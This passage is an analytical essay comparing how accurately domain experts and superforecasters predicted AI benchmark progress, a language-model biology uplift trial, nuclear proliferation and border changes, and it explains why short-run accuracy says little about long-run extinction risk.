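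The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It counts 172 questions in the tournament, apparently treating each deadline as a separate question. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the 3rd percentile.

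The near-tie may be due as much to the questions as to the forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Their combined median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Both rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

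Unlikely events reveal very little about who is the better forecaster. The nuclear experts' median forecast was a 2% chance of a nuclear attack killing more than 1,000 people by 2024, and the superforecasters' was 1.5%. No such attack happened, so the Brier scores for those medians are 0.0004 and 0.0002, where lower is better. AI did reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and on that question the AI experts scored 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95. The gap between the groups on the AI question is nearly 700 times as large as the gap on the nuclear question. A plain average of Brier scores would therefore depend almost entirely on the few questions with surprising answers.

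### AI progress

Most of the surprises were about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the olympiad:

| What happened | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
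| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. These outcomes aren't independent. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which could have produced all four surprises. If we count them as a single surprise, the results favour the experts by a factor of about 2.5. If we treated them as independent and multiplied the ratios, the factor would be about 65.

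The experts were closer, but their forecasts were still inaccurate. If we treat each row as a yes-or-no question, their average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

AI has continued to improve quickly. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May 2026 how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length means the time a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

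The panel also forecast whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median forecasts for 2030 were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution, so a proof published in 2029 would come too late to count. AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

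These results are about how fast AI improves, while the two groups in the XPT disagreed about how dangerous it will be. The results support the experts on one step in the argument for high AI risk, since rapid progress gives less reason to think dangerous systems are a long way off. They provide no evidence about what goals such systems would have or whether people could control them.

### A laboratory trial

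In biology, the superforecasters came closer to the result of a trial that tested whether language models help beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting a series of tasks without instruction. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading language models of summer 2025, while the others had only the internet.

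Only nine people completed the three core tasks: four of the 77 with language models, and five of the 76 without. The survey of forecasters by Parry and colleagues had collected predictions before the results were known:

| Share completing the core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Median virologist | 40% | 30% |
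| Trial team's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the superforecasters' and the virologists'. The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between them was statistically significant. The closest to significance was the difference between the virologists' and everyone else's forecasts for the participants with language models (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than three quarters of the samples, so the ranking is likely but not certain. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters over 12 questions about the trial, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist.

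The virologists' forecasts suggest that they mainly expected too much of beginners, rather than of AI. After years of doing this work, they may have forgotten how hard it is to learn from a screen. Their medians imply that language models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied success on the core sequence by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. The estimate is close to what the virologists' medians imply.

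The trial was also too small to show that the superforecasters were wrong about the size of the effect. Their medians imply slightly more than a doubling of the odds of success, and Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The trial does show that most of the forecasters overestimated how many beginners would succeed, and that the virologists' median was the furthest from the result.

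### Nuclear forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Specialists have done better over longer periods, at least on the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997, some for 25 years ahead. They counted 15 people as specialists in nuclear proliferation because nuclear weapons were a large part of their professional work. The others were highly educated generalists. Nobody was yet called a superforecaster, so this comparison differs from the XPT's.

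In each survey, participants estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries, and any terrorist group, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and test one. India, Pakistan and North Korea later did both.

| Average forecast, 25 years ahead | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that became declared nuclear powers | 72% | 52% |
| Countries and groups that did not | 9% | 13% |

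Over all periods, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034 and the generalists' was 0.057. Always predicting no change would have scored 0.08.

When specialists in the study by Tetlock and colleagues gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, while generalists were wrong 45% of the time. The researchers had suspected that specialists would raise more false alarms, since a specialist in proliferation looks more important when proliferation looks likely. The result counts against the version of the specialist explanation in which people exaggerate the dangers they study. It also gives some support to the forecasts of the nuclear experts in the two recent studies, who gave lower odds of new nuclear states than the superforecasters did.

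Specialists had no such advantage on borders. In 1997, participants forecast 40 possible secessions and boundary changes, of which nine took place within 25 years. The nine border specialists gave the changes that happened an average chance of 37%, against 41% for everyone else, and both groups gave 14% to those that did not. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists did better on proliferation because the science behind it is better developed. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of a secession are much harder to identify in advance.

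The 1997 survey also asked about nuclear war, which it defined as the use of at least one nuclear weapon in combat. The averages were:

| Nuclear weapon used within | Proliferation specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No country used a nuclear weapon in those first 25 years, so the specialists have scored better so far. But given no nuclear use in that period, their averages imply about a 20% chance of it in the next 25 years, compared with about 15% for the generalists. The specialists seem to have expected a calm period followed by a more dangerous one, and only their forecast for the calm period has been tested.

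In 1997, then, nuclear specialists were no more worried than educated generalists, but in 2022 and 2024 they were more worried than superforecasters. This fits the superforecaster explanation, because the gap appears only when specialists are compared with superforecasters. But the evidence is thin. Only 11 specialists took part in 1997, and the use of one weapon is far milder than a catastrophe. Even in the XPT, specialists and superforecasters hardly differed on small nuclear attacks. The 1997 participants also had to round their answers to the nearest 10 percentage points, so anything below 5% became zero, which is a crude way to measure opinions about rare events.

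### Do experts expect more change in their own field?

If specialists tend to expect faster progress in the technologies they follow, that would help explain why the climate experts were too hopeful about hydrogen and carbon capture. It would also mean that the AI experts did better partly because their field happened to speed up.

| Subject | Who expected more change | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|
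| AI tests and the mathematical olympiad | AI experts | AI experts |
| Hydrogen and carbon capture | Climate experts | Superforecasters |
| Beginners in a laboratory | Virologists | Superforecasters |
| New nuclear states | Generalists, slightly | Nuclear specialists |
| National borders | Neither | Neither |

Only the first two rows clearly fit. The virologists overestimated what beginners could do, which is different from expecting a field to change quickly. The nuclear specialists expected slightly less change than the generalists did, and were better at predicting where it would happen. Their knowledge helped them there, so knowledge may have helped the AI experts too. With one technology that advanced quickly and one that disappointed, we can't tell whether the experts' forecasts came from knowledge or from a habit of expecting fast change.

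A better test would use questions on which AI progressed more slowly than expected. If AI experts do well only because they always expect fast progress, they should do worse than superforecasters on these questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a benchmark on which forecasters overestimated AI's progress. It also reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. This finding suggests short-run and long-run expectations about AI are correlated, but it doesn't compare experts with superforecasters.

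Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower progress than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the expert panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters expected it by 2047 and the experts by 2050. Participants also rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which halved the difference between them in nine months. If the superforecasters' estimates of AI risk were low in 2022 because they expected slow progress,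 those estimates should have risen since.

Even in 2025, superforecasters were meaningfully more optimistic than experts on a few subjects, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Wave 2* (2025), the institute asked what share of sales of recently approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI. For 2040, the median superforecaster said 45% and the median expert 25%.

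Where superforecasters expect slower change, they may be thinking about obstacles outside the laboratory. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, expected self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3%. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that he gave more weight to regulation and the physical work of expanding from city to city. He is only one forecaster, and he does not expect everything to be slow, since his answer to the Millennium Prize question was twice the expert median.

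### Why short-run accuracy says little about extinction

Participants who did well on the resolved questions gave much the same estimates of long-run risk as those who did badly. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The later survey about the laboratory trial weakly favours lower estimates. The 15 people who best predicted the trial put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all the forecasters. Parry and colleagues consider this difference small, given how widely the forecasts varied.

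We would expect to find no correlation if the two tasks require different skills, or if they require the same skill but 38 questions are too few to measure it. Testing how well someone judges small probabilities would take far more questions. Suppose one forecaster gives every event in a set a 3% chance and another gives each 0.38%, like the AI experts and superforecasters on AI extinction. Each time an event fails to happen, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03. For the evidence to favour the second forecaster by 20 to 1, we would need about 112 independent events, none of which happened. For the medians on extinction from engineered pathogens, 1% and 0.01%, we would need about 300.

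Extinction from AI is a single event, so even the outcome in 2100 won't show which group was closer. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity had died out, and its survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only 1.03, which is almost no evidence.

People who expect little change also tend to do well on the questions that have resolved. A rule that always predicts no disaster will score very well every year until a disaster happens. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated their own results as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' actual average Brier score on nuclear war was 0.01 and the generalists' was 0.06, where lower is better. With the war, the scores would have been 0.85 and 0.73, making the generalists the better forecasters even though the specialists' reasoning would have been the same.

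For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophic risks. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability p receives a penalty of −ln p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero, whereas the Brier penalty can never exceed 1. If an AI catastrophe happened by 2100, the Brier penalties would be 0.96 for the superforecasters' 2.13% and 0.77 for the experts' 12%, while the logarithmic penalties would be 3.8 and 2.1. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a rare disaster, but it still can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

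The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, since they gave it nine times the probability, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.1. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk from those who don't.
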